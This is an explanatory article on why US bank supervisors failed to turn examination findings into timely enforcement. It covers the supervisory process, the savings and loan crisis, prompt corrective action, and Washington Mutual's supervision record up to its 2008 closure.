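# Bank supervisory failures despite continuous oversight, from Washington Mutual to Silicon Valley Bank

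## How bank supervisors find problems and are meant to act on them

Bank supervision is the continuing official review of an individual bank's condition and conduct, while regulation means writing rules for all banks. In the United States, government examiners inspect banks, year-round at the largest ones, and write down what each bank must fix. Examiners spent years at Washington Mutual, the mortgage lender whose collapse in September 2008 is the largest bank failure in US history, and at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They had described in writing many of the weaknesses that later destroyed both banks, but supervisors did not turn these findings into binding orders in time.

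### Why governments watch banks

A bank's customers can withdraw their deposits on any day, but the bank has put most of that money into mortgages, business loans and bonds that are repaid over years. Losses on those assets fall first on the bank's capital, which is the shareholders' own money. A bank with $100 of assets, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 and still repay every depositor, but if it loses $9, it can't repay them all in full. A bank can fail well before its losses reach that point if depositors become afraid, because no bank holds enough cash to pay all of them at once, and anyone who suspects trouble does best by withdrawing first.

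Deposit insurance removes most of that fear. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, from a fund that the banks pay into. But insured depositors get their money back whether the bank was prudent or reckless, so they have little reason to read its accounts. Shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, but if it fails they can lose only their stake, and the fund covers the rest. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenders to an ordinary company would set conditions and check that the company met them. The government has taken on much of the risk of lending to banks, so it does the checking too.

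None of this requires supervisors to prevent every bank failure. Newell (2023) made that point to a House subcommittee after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, explaining in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* that bankers run banks and that the supervisor's job is to get unsafe practices corrected before they cause a bank to fail. Newell, a bank-regulation lawyer who once worked at the Federal Reserve, criticizes how supervisors do that job, but few supervisors would dispute his description of it.

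### Who supervises whom

*Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that a bank's supervisor depends mostly on who granted its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. A state's banking agency supervises state-chartered banks alongside one federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it has not. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. Because the FDIC's fund pays when any insured bank fails, the FDIC can act as a second supervisor at banks where another agency has the lead.

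In 2008 a fourth agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), was Washington Mutual's main supervisor. Since 1989 it had supervised thrifts, savings institutions that had to keep most of their assets in mortgage lending. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and split its work among the other three agencies.

Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so both a state agency and the Federal Reserve supervised it. Within the Federal Reserve, the Board of Governors in Washington holds the legal authority and delegates daily supervision to twelve regional Reserve Banks, in this case San Francisco's. The Board's staff take a larger part in supervising banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Reserve Bank formally decides a bank's ratings, but in practice the Board's staff also have to agree, according to the Federal Reserve's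 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The same Board staff help to grade each Reserve Bank's supervision every year. The review identified this as a potential conflict because Reserve Bank staff may defer to the people who grade them.

### One supervisory cycle

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced a rule that lets more small banks use the longer interval. At most large banks, a team works throughout the year instead of making a single annual visit, which is called "continuous" supervision. Most banks are examined in separate visits. In March 2024, the FDIC supervised 2,853 institutions that way and 55 continuously.

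The team meets the bank's managers every week, month or quarter, reads the risk reports those managers use, and exchanges information with other agencies. What it learns informs the year's targeted examinations, each of which covers one subject in depth, such as liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash fast enough to meet withdrawals). Examiners sometimes conduct a "horizontal" examination, asking several banks the same questions at once to compare their answers.

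Before examiners send a criticism to a bank, senior supervisors, specialists and lawyers review the evidence for it at vetting meetings. OCC examiners on large banks must record why a proposed finding was left out of the final letter. The FDIC had no formal vetting process for large banks when GAO reviewed the agency's practices, and examiners at two banks complained of managers who changed conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome dissent. Vetting catches mistakes and makes it harder for one person to favor a bank, but it also takes time.

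Supervisors send the remaining findings to the bank's board of directors in writing. The Federal Reserve has two grades of finding. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is an important weakness that the bank must fix over a reasonable period. A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is more urgent. It can be a significant risk to the bank's soundness, a serious breach of law, or an old criticism that the bank has neglected. The Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, defines both grades and prescribes their wording, which differs only by the word "immediately". The OCC uses only the MRA. The FDIC long had its own "matters requiring board attention", but a joint rule with the OCC has now turned these into MRAs, Consumer Finance Monitor reported.

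The Federal Reserve expects letters to reach a large bank within 60 days of the end of an examination, but they are often late. At the one large bank whose letters GAO timed, 89 of 160 met the target, and the late ones missed it by a median of 28 days.

The board must then reply in writing with a plan and dates. No agency has a standard deadline for fixing the problem. At the OCC, the bank and the supervisor negotiate one. Federal Reserve examiners told GAO that a bank's managers may need one or two annual cycles just to understand a problem's root cause. A finding stays open until someone confirms that the fix works. Of the 6,775 findings the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023, GAO estimated that 72 percent closed within two years and 12 percent stayed open for more than four.

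Who does the confirming has changed recently. The 2013 guidance let examiners rely on the bank's internal auditors when following up an MRA. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, an April 2026 memo from the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision staff, made this the rule wherever the internal audit function is sound. It also told examiners to stop testing whether a repair lasts; if it fails later, they should issue a new finding or do something more forceful. (The Federal Reserve issued a further version of the memo in September 2026.)

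### The rating, and the step from 2 to 3

At the end of the cycle, supervisors summarize their findings in a rating. The rating for banks is called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (for most banks, chiefly the risk that interest rates move against them). Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank as a whole a composite score. They use judgment to set the composite rather than averaging the components, and they can give one component more weight where a bank's situation calls for it. Only the bank's directors and senior managers learn the result. Supervisors rate large holding companies on a separate scale that uses words instead of numbers.

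The *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) sets the scale, which runs from 1 to 5. It was issued by the FFIEC, the council through which the federal agencies coordinate examinations. A bank rated 1 is sound in every respect, and one rated 2 is "fundamentally sound". A bank rated 3 gives cause for concern, although failure "appears unlikely". Failure is a distinct possibility at 4 and highly probable at 5.

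The step from 2 to 3 matters most for the cases. A bank rated 2 has moderate weaknesses that its managers are able and willing to correct, so the supervisor's response is "informal and limited". A bank rated 3 may have managers who lack the ability or the will, and it needs more than normal supervision, which can include enforcement. The choice between a 2 and a 3 therefore depends largely on whether the supervisor still trusts management to deal with the problem. A bank with plenty of capital, good profits and a long list of open findings can remain a 2 for as long as the supervisor trusts its managers.

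Supervisors are expected to act when a bank's CAMELS rating is 3 or worse. Federal Reserve guidance generally calls for informal action at 3 and formal action at 4 or 5. The OCC is stricter and will likely take formal action at 3, while the FDIC typically takes either informal or formal action. According to a comment letter on CAMELS that Independent Banker published, community banks with these ratings also face extra examinations, trouble getting approval for a merger or a new branch, loss of the 18-month examination cycle, and higher insurance premiums.

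The supervisors of Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank worked under the 1996 text, which gives management "special consideration" in the composite rating. This lets examiners mark down a badly run bank before the losses arrive. Under the April 2026 memo, Federal Reserve staff are to give management no more weight than the other components. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to drop the special consideration at all the agencies.

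### The ladder of measures

Escalation is the move from a finding to something stronger. In rough order of force, the measures are these:

| Measure | Who decides | Public? | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (MRA or MRIA) | The examination team, after vetting | No | The work of fixing the problem |
| Downgrade | The supervising agency; at the Federal Reserve, the Reserve Bank, with Board staff for large banks | No | Higher premiums, more examinations, obstacles to expansion |
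| Informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding | The agency drafts it and the bank agrees | No | Written commitments that no court can enforce |
| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine | The agency's headquarters, often with the bank's consent | Usually | A legal duty, penalties for breach, bad publicity |
| Limit on growth or dividends | The agency, or the law itself once capital is low | Depends on the instrument | Lost business, unhappy shareholders |
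| Removal of managers | The agency, after a hearing if the manager contests it | Usually | Loss of its leaders, whom the order also bars from other banks |
| Closure | Normally the authority that chartered the bank | Yes | The end of the bank; shareholders usually lose everything |

Supervisors do not have to take these steps in a fixed order. A limit on growth may be part of a memorandum or a formal order, and a supervisor facing an emergency can skip steps. The last step, closing a bank, involves more than one agency. GAO's earlier *Bank Supervision* report, of March 2024, records that state supervisors closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank and named the FDIC as receiver, the body that takes over a failed bank and pays its insured depositors.

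Lower-level supervisory measures have less force than their wording suggests. Supervisors write in an MRA that the bank "is required to" act, but, as Newell pointed out, the agencies created the MRA system as internal procedure and no statute expressly provides for it. If a bank ignores an MRA, the only consequence it faces is possible escalation to a stronger measure. The bank has to believe that supervisors will escalate, and with few exceptions they can choose not to. The main exception is prompt corrective action, a 1991 rule that requires specific measures as a bank's capital falls below set thresholds.

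GAO found a case in which the OCC escalated as intended. Examiners criticized a community bank's risk assessments and credit controls. About three months later, they began a targeted examination of its financial technology business, found two violations of law, took informal enforcement action, and warned of stronger action. When the bank missed its commitments and kept growing that business aggressively, the OCC took formal enforcement action.

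The process can go much more slowly. The Federal Reserve has a 50-day target for preparing certain routine enforcement actions but no required time frame for complex ones, which are likely to matter most. A memorandum for a large state-chartered bank has to go through the Reserve Bank, the Board's supervision staff, the Board's lawyers and the state agency. In one case GAO cites, the Federal Reserve downgraded a large institution in June 2022 and issued an informal action, the mildest kind, about ten months later.

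The threshold for each supervisory step has also risen. Under the April 2026 memo, a Federal Reserve finding about a bank's soundness requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or significant harm that has already happened. Weaknesses that don't meet this standard get a nonbinding "observation". Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, staff began reviewing every open finding about soundness in February 2026 and closed or downgraded some that did not fit the standard. A comparable OCC and FDIC test has been in force since November 2. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice counts as unsafe under that test only if it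 is likely to do material harm to the bank or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, or if the harm has already occurred.

### Forbearance, deference and slow escalation

When a bank fails with many supervisory findings unresolved, people tend to say that the supervisors "did nothing", which can refer to at least three different faults.

*Forbearance* is a choice not to use a power that the facts would justify using. For example, an agency's leaders might agree that a lender's losses warrant a public order but decide not to sign it because the news could spoil the lender's attempt to sell shares.

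*Deference to management* means accepting a bank's assurances, models or timetable in place of the supervisor's own judgment. An agency defers, for example, if its examiners estimate a bank's likely loan losses at $400 million but it uses the $150 million estimate from the bank's model, on the grounds that the bank knows its borrowers best.

*Slow escalation* happens when supervisors intend to act but take too long. For example, an agency might decide in March that a bank needs a binding agreement, pass drafts among four offices until December, and finish the text the week after the bank closes.

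All three assume that somebody at the agency had seen the problem. Failing to see it is a separate fault. Examiners who never ask how many of a bank's depositors work in the same industry cannot escalate that risk or choose to tolerate it. These faults need different remedies, because an enforcement deadline will not help an examiner who is looking at the wrong risk, and an official who has already decided to wait will not act sooner because of a better risk model.

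In real cases these faults overlap and can be hard to tell apart. An official who defers to a bank's timetable will also escalate slowly, and forbearance can look like patience if nobody records the reason for it. Internal documents sometimes show which fault occurred. A memo recommending an order, followed by a decision against it, suggests forbearance, while an unfinished draft suggests slow escalation. If the agency's file repeats the bank's own estimate with no sign that anyone checked it, deference is more likely.

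## The savings and loan crisis and the law against delay

US thrift supervisors knew in the early 1980s that hundreds of the institutions they oversaw were insolvent, but kept them open. The cost of this forbearance led Congress to pass prompt corrective action, which limits how long supervisors may wait before acting.

At the time, most people called thrifts savings and loan associations. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised them and ran their deposit insurance fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). The OTS took over from the Bank Board in 1989.

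### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

A typical thrift in 1980 held fixed-rate mortgages made years earlier. When interest rates rose sharply, it had to pay depositors more while still earning the old rates on its mortgages. The industry earned $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the decade. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with a combined $220 billion in assets had no tangible capital, which is capital excluding intangible items such as goodwill.

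A national commission later estimated that closing those thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and didn't want to alarm the public with mass closures. Many officials also believed the losses were only "on paper" and would reverse when interest rates came down.

So the Bank Board relaxed its standards instead, cutting the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. New thrifts could take 20 years to reach even that level, so an owner could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

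The Bank Board also changed its accounting rules. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and record the part not yet deducted as an asset. The change to goodwill had the largest effect. If a healthy thrift took over a failed one with mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000, it recorded the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982, it could write off that asset over as long as 40 years instead of ten. Goodwill across the industry rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion in eighteen months. By then it made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported under the Bank Board's rules.

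This made enforcement harder, because the Bank Board based its enforcement actions on capital as measured under its own rules, and a deeply insolvent thrift could still meet those rules. The Bank Board also had only about five enforcement lawyers through 1984, and it tended to settle for weaker orders that thrifts would not contest.

Meanwhile, Congress and several states allowed thrifts to enter riskier lines of business. Federal thrifts could now lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. On a two-year loan of $1 million, a thrift might add its $40,000 fee and $240,000 of interest to the amount lent, then book the fee as income before the developer had paid anything. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985. Empire Savings, of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

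Interest rates fell in 1983, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, so the officials who had called the losses temporary were partly right. But thrifts without tangible capital still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and the Bank Board let them grow along with the rest of the industry.

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, an article by Curry and Shibut in the FDIC's journal, put the final cost of the 1,043 thrifts that failed from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of it and the thrift industry paid the rest. The FDIC's earlier history put the total at about $160 billion. Delay does not account for the whole gap between $25 billion and $153 billion. Some of the thrifts that failed later were solvent in 1983 or did not exist yet, and the collapse of property prices in the Southwest would have ruined some of them under any supervisor.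 Even so, the FDIC's historians concluded that the government could have avoided much of the cost by acting in the early 1980s.

They compare the savings and loans with mutual savings banks, which suffered the same interest-rate squeeze. The FDIC insured the mutual savings banks and had the money to close the worst of them. It gave others time while keeping them "on a tight leash", and its losses were far smaller. Forbearance was much more dangerous when insolvent institutions could also grow and move into new kinds of lending.

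### Why an insolvent thrift gets more expensive

If a supervisor today closes a thrift with assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 5. If the thrift stays open instead, its owners could take a bet with a 20 percent chance of gaining 30 and an 80 percent chance of losing 25.

| | Assets | Owners get | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed today | 95 | 0 | 5 |
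| Bet wins (20%) | 125 | 25 | 0 |
| Bet loses (80%) | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Average if the thrift bets | 81 | 5 | 24 |

The bet loses 14 on average (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 25 = −14), so nobody would take it with their own money. But the owners have no money left in the thrift. They collect 25 if the bet wins and lose nothing if it fails, so it is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5 to them. The insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 0.8 × 30 = 24. Of the extra 19, 14 is the average loss on the bet and 5 is a transfer to the owners.

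Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and it can start before a thrift is insolvent. If the same thrift had assets of 110, its owners would turn down the bet because it would reduce their stake from 10 to 8 on average. With assets of 105, they would accept because their stake would rise from 5 to 7 on average. The owners gain on average from this bet whenever capital is below 7.5, so a supervisor who waits until capital reaches zero has waited too long.

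Insolvent thrifts could also raise more money to gamble with, since insured depositors will lend to an insolvent institution that pays slightly higher interest. In Texas, where many insolvent thrifts were bidding for deposits, even sound banks had to pay an estimated half a percentage point more to keep theirs.

### Lincoln Savings

Lincoln Savings and Loan, of Irvine, California, belonged to a company run by Charles Keating. In March 1986 the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which supervised thrifts in the region, began to examine Lincoln's rapid growth and investments. The bank's examiners identified $135 million of losses early on, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L* reported.

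On April 9, 1987, US Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle met the San Francisco examiners to question them about the length of the examination. All five had received large political contributions from Keating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Events in the Keating Five Case* (1991). The Nation's *S&Ls, Big Banks and Other Triumphs of Capitalism* put the total at $1.3 million.

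The San Francisco office went ahead anyway and in May recommended that the government seize Lincoln. The Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, was due to leave at the end of June. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Gray later said that he had too little time left to complete a seizure, but that the new board could have acted within two months. Instead the new chairman, Danny Wall, barred the San Francisco office from acting. In May 1988 the Bank Board removed Lincoln from that office's supervision and sent in a new team of examiners from Washington.

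Wall's board had reasons besides politics. It found that regulators had leaked information damaging to Lincoln, and it suspected the San Francisco staff of worsening a bad relationship with Keating. Officials in Washington also called the first examination incomplete and wrong on some points. Board member Roger Martin said in the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring of Ex-Government Officials Cited* that he had never encountered political interference. An agency needs to check a recommendation from staff who are feuding with the owner. But Washington's officials conceded that their own examination led to the same result, the Los Angeles Times reported, and by then Lincoln had stayed open for almost two more years.

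The government took control of Lincoln on April 14, 1989, at an eventual cost to taxpayers of $2.6 billion. These figures don't measure the cost of the delay, because the $135 million was only an early count of losses and some of the damage already existed in 1987. In 1990, federal judge Stanley Sporkin ruled that the conduct of Keating and other top officers "amounted to a looting of Lincoln", as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. People who had bought the parent company's bonds, many of them at Lincoln's branches, were trying to recover $200 million that deposit insurance did not cover.

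### Why a supervisor may prefer to wait

Lincoln had powerful friends, and FSLIC had too little money. But economists have argued that supervisors have reasons to delay even without these pressures.

Edward Kane, who called insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies", set out one argument in *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989). Officials hold their posts for a few years and want to leave with a clean record. A closure brings angry owners, complaints from politicians and a loss that everyone can see. Waiting leaves the bill to a successor, and to taxpayers who aren't watching closely. Some officials also hope to work in the industry later, which gives them another reason not to offend it. (The head of San Francisco's 1986 examination team did go to work for Lincoln, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big-Name Staff at Issue in Lincoln S&L Furor*, but that team's report was a harsh one, so it's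 poor evidence of a favor.)

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) presents a formal model in which a supervisor delays closing troubled banks even without lobbying or job offers. The public can't tell how good the supervisor is at monitoring banks, and the supervisor cares about its reputation. Closing a troubled bank shows the public that the monitoring may have failed, but if the supervisor waits, the bank may recover without the public learning of the problem. The supervisor therefore leaves open some banks whose closure would benefit the public.

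In the worked example, waiting gives the supervisor the same one-in-five chance as the owners that the problem will disappear. If a failure that costs 30 hurts the supervisor's career about as much as one that costs 5, waiting is the better choice for the supervisor too.

These theories are hard to test because, from outside, a supervisor protecting its reputation looks much like one that honestly expects a recovery. Commercial banks provide the best evidence from the period that delay wasn't only a problem of insolvent insurers and thrift lobbyists. In 1991 GAO studied 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither improved capital levels nor corrected the underlying problems. All three federal bank supervisors preferred to work informally with banks. GAO judged that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases, and found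 that banks were more likely to improve when supervisors took such action. These findings fit Kane's account, but they are also consistent with examiners sincerely believing that cooperation works. GAO wanted supervisors to have less discretion and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to act on specific unsafe practices.

### Prompt corrective action

In December 1991, Congress required regulators to act when a bank weakened, but it defined weakness mainly by capital. The law sorts banks into five categories and imposes harsher measures on each lower one. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives the thresholds below, which were in force in June 2026 for banks in the Federal Reserve System. The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets at less than their full value. Common equity is the narrowest measure of capital,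 Tier 1 adds a little to it, and total capital also includes items such as loan-loss reserves. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by assets without risk weighting.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity Tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
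| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or merger, a cap on deposit rates, or dismissal of managers; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | Applies when tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less; closure, normally within 90 days |

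A bank must meet the threshold for every capital ratio to count as well or adequately capitalized. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. During the 2008 crisis the Tier 1 thresholds were lower and there was no common equity test.

The statute, in govinfo's *Title 12*, sets most of the deadlines. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the agency generally has 60 days to rule on it. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the agency has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator to run the bank. The agency can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the agency records why that action would be better, and it must renew the decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the agency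 must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, meets several tests of recovery, and is certified as viable by the heads of both the agency and the FDIC.

Much of the law appears to address what went wrong in the 1980s. The limit on growth would have stopped an undercapitalized thrift from expanding its risky bets, and the cap on deposit rates makes it harder to outbid sound banks for deposits. Closing a bank when its capital falls to 2 percent of assets is meant to leave enough to repay depositors. The law also makes delay more damaging to the supervisor's reputation, because the agency's inspector general must investigate the supervision and explain what happened when a failure causes a material loss to the insurance fund.

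Supervisors still have considerable discretion. They choose among most of the measures for a significantly undercapitalized bank. If a bank engages in unsafe practices, they can treat it as if it were one category lower, but they don't have to.

### Capital falls late

The law's weakness is that it relies on reported capital to trigger action. Reported capital falls when a bank recognizes a loss, but managers estimate much of that loss themselves and may not want to report bad news. A loan to a developer can still look healthy after the project stalls, because the loan includes money to pay the interest. By the time capital falls below a threshold, the bank may have been in trouble for a year or more. Managers can also inflate the reported figure, as IndyMac did in 2008 by backdating new capital.

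The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without ever being classified as undercapitalized. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1 percent at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

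That comparison covers only failed banks, so it omits any that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds, as well as 46 undercapitalized banks that dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Supervisors told GAO that the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and led to better bids. These benefits fall well short of the law's aim of resolving troubled banks at the least possible cost to the fund.

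GAO's data also show that the trigger came late. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.3 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy banks. By the end of 2008 the figure was 8.7 percent, compared with 2.2 percent at healthy banks. Yet 40 percent of the failed banks that went through prompt corrective action skipped the first of the three undercapitalized categories. Nearly half failed after being undercapitalized for two quarters or less. A joint review by the agencies' inspectors general, which the Federal Reserve OIG (2011) published, found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do. GAO recommended that supervisors consider triggers other than capital.

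Supervisors could act without the trigger, though, and had usually noticed problems early. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four in five had been on a supervisor's watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. Downgrades came later, and most failed banks went from a CAMELS rating of 2 to a 4 in a single quarter, skipping the 3 at which informal action normally begins. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action other than prompt corrective action until their last 180 days. For later failures, that share fell to about 22 percent.

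## Washington Mutual: years of findings without enforcement

Washington Mutual's reported capital stayed in the top category until the day the bank closed, so prompt corrective action never required the OTS to act, and the agency had to rely on its own judgment. Its examiners criticized the bank's mortgage lending every year from 2003, yet the OTS rated the bank fundamentally sound until February 2008 and never took formal enforcement action over that lending.

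### The bank and its loans

Washington Mutual was founded in Seattle in 1889 and grew by buying other lenders. By the mid-2000s it had more than $300 billion in assets and was by far the largest thrift the OTS supervised. In 2005 its managers decided to move away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages toward riskier loans, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations dated the change to 2004 in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

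Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, attracted Washington Mutual because they were more profitable. In 2006 managers told the board that the bank gained $1.50 on every $100 of subprime loans it sold, but only 19 cents on every $100 of fixed-rate loans.

The bank's main product was the option adjustable-rate mortgage, or Option ARM, which made up 47 percent of the home loans it held at the end of 2007. Each month, the borrower could make a full payment, pay only the interest, or pay a minimum based on an introductory rate that usually lasted one month. After that month the minimum often didn't cover the interest, and the bank added the shortfall to the debt. After five years, or sooner if the debt had grown too large, the bank reset the minimum at a level that would pay off the loan. It expected this to raise payments by 60 percent on average.

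By the end of 2007, balances were growing on 84 percent of these loans by value. Accounting rules let the bank record the unpaid interest as income if it reasonably expected to collect the money, and it recorded $1.42 billion that year. The loans could therefore look profitable while the borrowers went further into debt.

The bank also did little to check whether borrowers could pay. On 73 percent of Option ARMs and about 90 percent of home equity loans, it accepted whatever income the applicant stated. Outside brokers and other lenders supplied about half to two-thirds of its mortgages in most years, because their loans cost $1,809 each to close, compared with $5,273 for loans made by the bank's own staff. The form sent to outside appraisers could include the homeowner's estimate of the home's value, which gave the appraiser a number to aim for.

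### What examiners found from 2004 to 2007

OTS examiners graded their findings at three levels and sent them to managers in memoranda. A "criticism" required a correction and a written reply. A "recommendation" was less serious but also required a correction, and acting on an "observation" was optional. The most important problems went into the annual examination report as matters for the board of directors. The table shows the OTS's findings and ratings beside the FDIC's private rating of the risk to its insurance fund, which ran from A (low) to E (serious).

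| Examination | OTS findings | Of which criticisms | OTS composite rating | FDIC risk rating | OTS enforcement over lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | 25 | 2 | B | None |
| 2004 | 116 | 11 | 2 | B, then B/C | None |
| 2005 | 64 | 11 | 2 | B/C | None |
| 2006 | 45 | 3 | 2 | B/C | None |
| 2007 | 68 | 1 | 2 | B/C, then C | None |
| 2008 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 | D, then E | Two informal actions |

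In 2004, as in 2003, examiners called the bank's underwriting (its process for deciding who gets a loan) less than satisfactory. They blamed loan systems left over from mergers, a sales culture built around market share, and the high volume of lending. They wanted managers' pay to depend partly on loan quality. They also told the board to make sure the risk-management department was effective and had enough resources, and to approve "a prudent subprime lending strategy". Managers presented plans to improve, and the OTS kept the rating at 2.

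In 2005 the bank designed a new pay plan, and the OTS closed the related finding. In June, examiners discovered that the bank had not carried out the plan as designed, according to a memorandum listed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Underwriting was still less than satisfactory. The annual examination report warned that the errors could erode loan quality if they continued, and that good market conditions were "masking potentially higher credit risk". The board was to ensure that managers followed through on their plans to improve underwriting and appraisals. That August the OTS left the composite rating at 2 and improved one component, sensitivity to market risk, from 3 to 2.

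**2006.** Examiners now found the underwriting of ordinary loans marginally satisfactory, but they were newly worried about Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender that the bank's parent company owned and wanted to move into the bank. An OTS memorandum of June 2005 had advised resolving every concern about the subprime business before any move. In January 2006, an OTS official wrote of the need to "rely on our relationship" with the bank to keep poor underwriting from spreading. The merger went ahead on March 1. In May, examiners found that Long Beach's errors were still too numerous and severe. In June, an official wrote that the OTS had given the bank "the benefit of the doubt" and still had the same concerns six months later. Managers promised to bring the errors within agreed limits by December 31.

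In 2007, subprime underwriting was still less than satisfactory, and the OTS again told the board to have errors reduced to the agreed limits. It also called for an effective risk-management department, as it had every year since 2004. In June, examiners reported that 14 employees were overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers. In November, during a review of appraisals, an OTS official was uneasy that the executive who had championed outsourcing them kept blaming other departments for problems.

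The federal agencies issued joint guidance on nontraditional mortgages in October 2006. Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, told the subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* that the OTS knew the bank did not fully follow the guidance. Examiners drafted a finding on the steps the bank planned to take and classified it as an observation, which made corrective action optional.

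In its September 2007 report, the OTS kept the bank's composite rating at 2 and raised its liquidity rating from 2 to 1, the best possible score. The market for reselling risky mortgages had collapsed that summer, and the bank ran short of cash a year later.

The drop in criticisms, from 25 in 2003 to one in 2007, partly reflects improvement in ordinary lending. But during those years the bank was also adding subprime and other high-risk loans and negotiating over the grades given to findings. In a May 2006 email, a Washington Mutual employee reported that a colleague had been "able to get the OTS to see the light" and lower an underwriting finding to a recommendation. From 2005 through 2007, while the OTS was repeating its findings, the bank made almost $618 billion of home loans.

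### 2008: enforcement follows the losses

The OTS began to act after the bank began to lose money.

| Date | At the bank | At the OTS |
|---|---|---|
| Oct.–Dec. 2007 | Loses $1.8 billion | Leaves the composite at 2 |
| Feb. 27, 2008 | | Cuts the composite to 3 |
| March 17 | Board adopts a resolution; the quarter ends with a $1.1 billion loss | Accepts the resolution as its first informal action over lending |
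| April | Parent company raises $7 billion and passes $3 billion to the bank | |
| June 30 | Second-quarter loss reaches $3.2 billion | Ends its examination and keeps the composite at 3 |
| July | Depositors withdraw about $10 billion in the weeks after IndyMac, another thrift, fails; parent adds $2 billion | Asks for a memorandum of understanding |
| Sept. 7 | Gets a new chief executive | Signs the memorandum |
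| Sept. 15–23 | Loses $16.7 billion of deposits after Lehman Brothers collapses | Cuts the composite to 4 on Sept. 18 |
| Sept. 25 | | Closes the bank |

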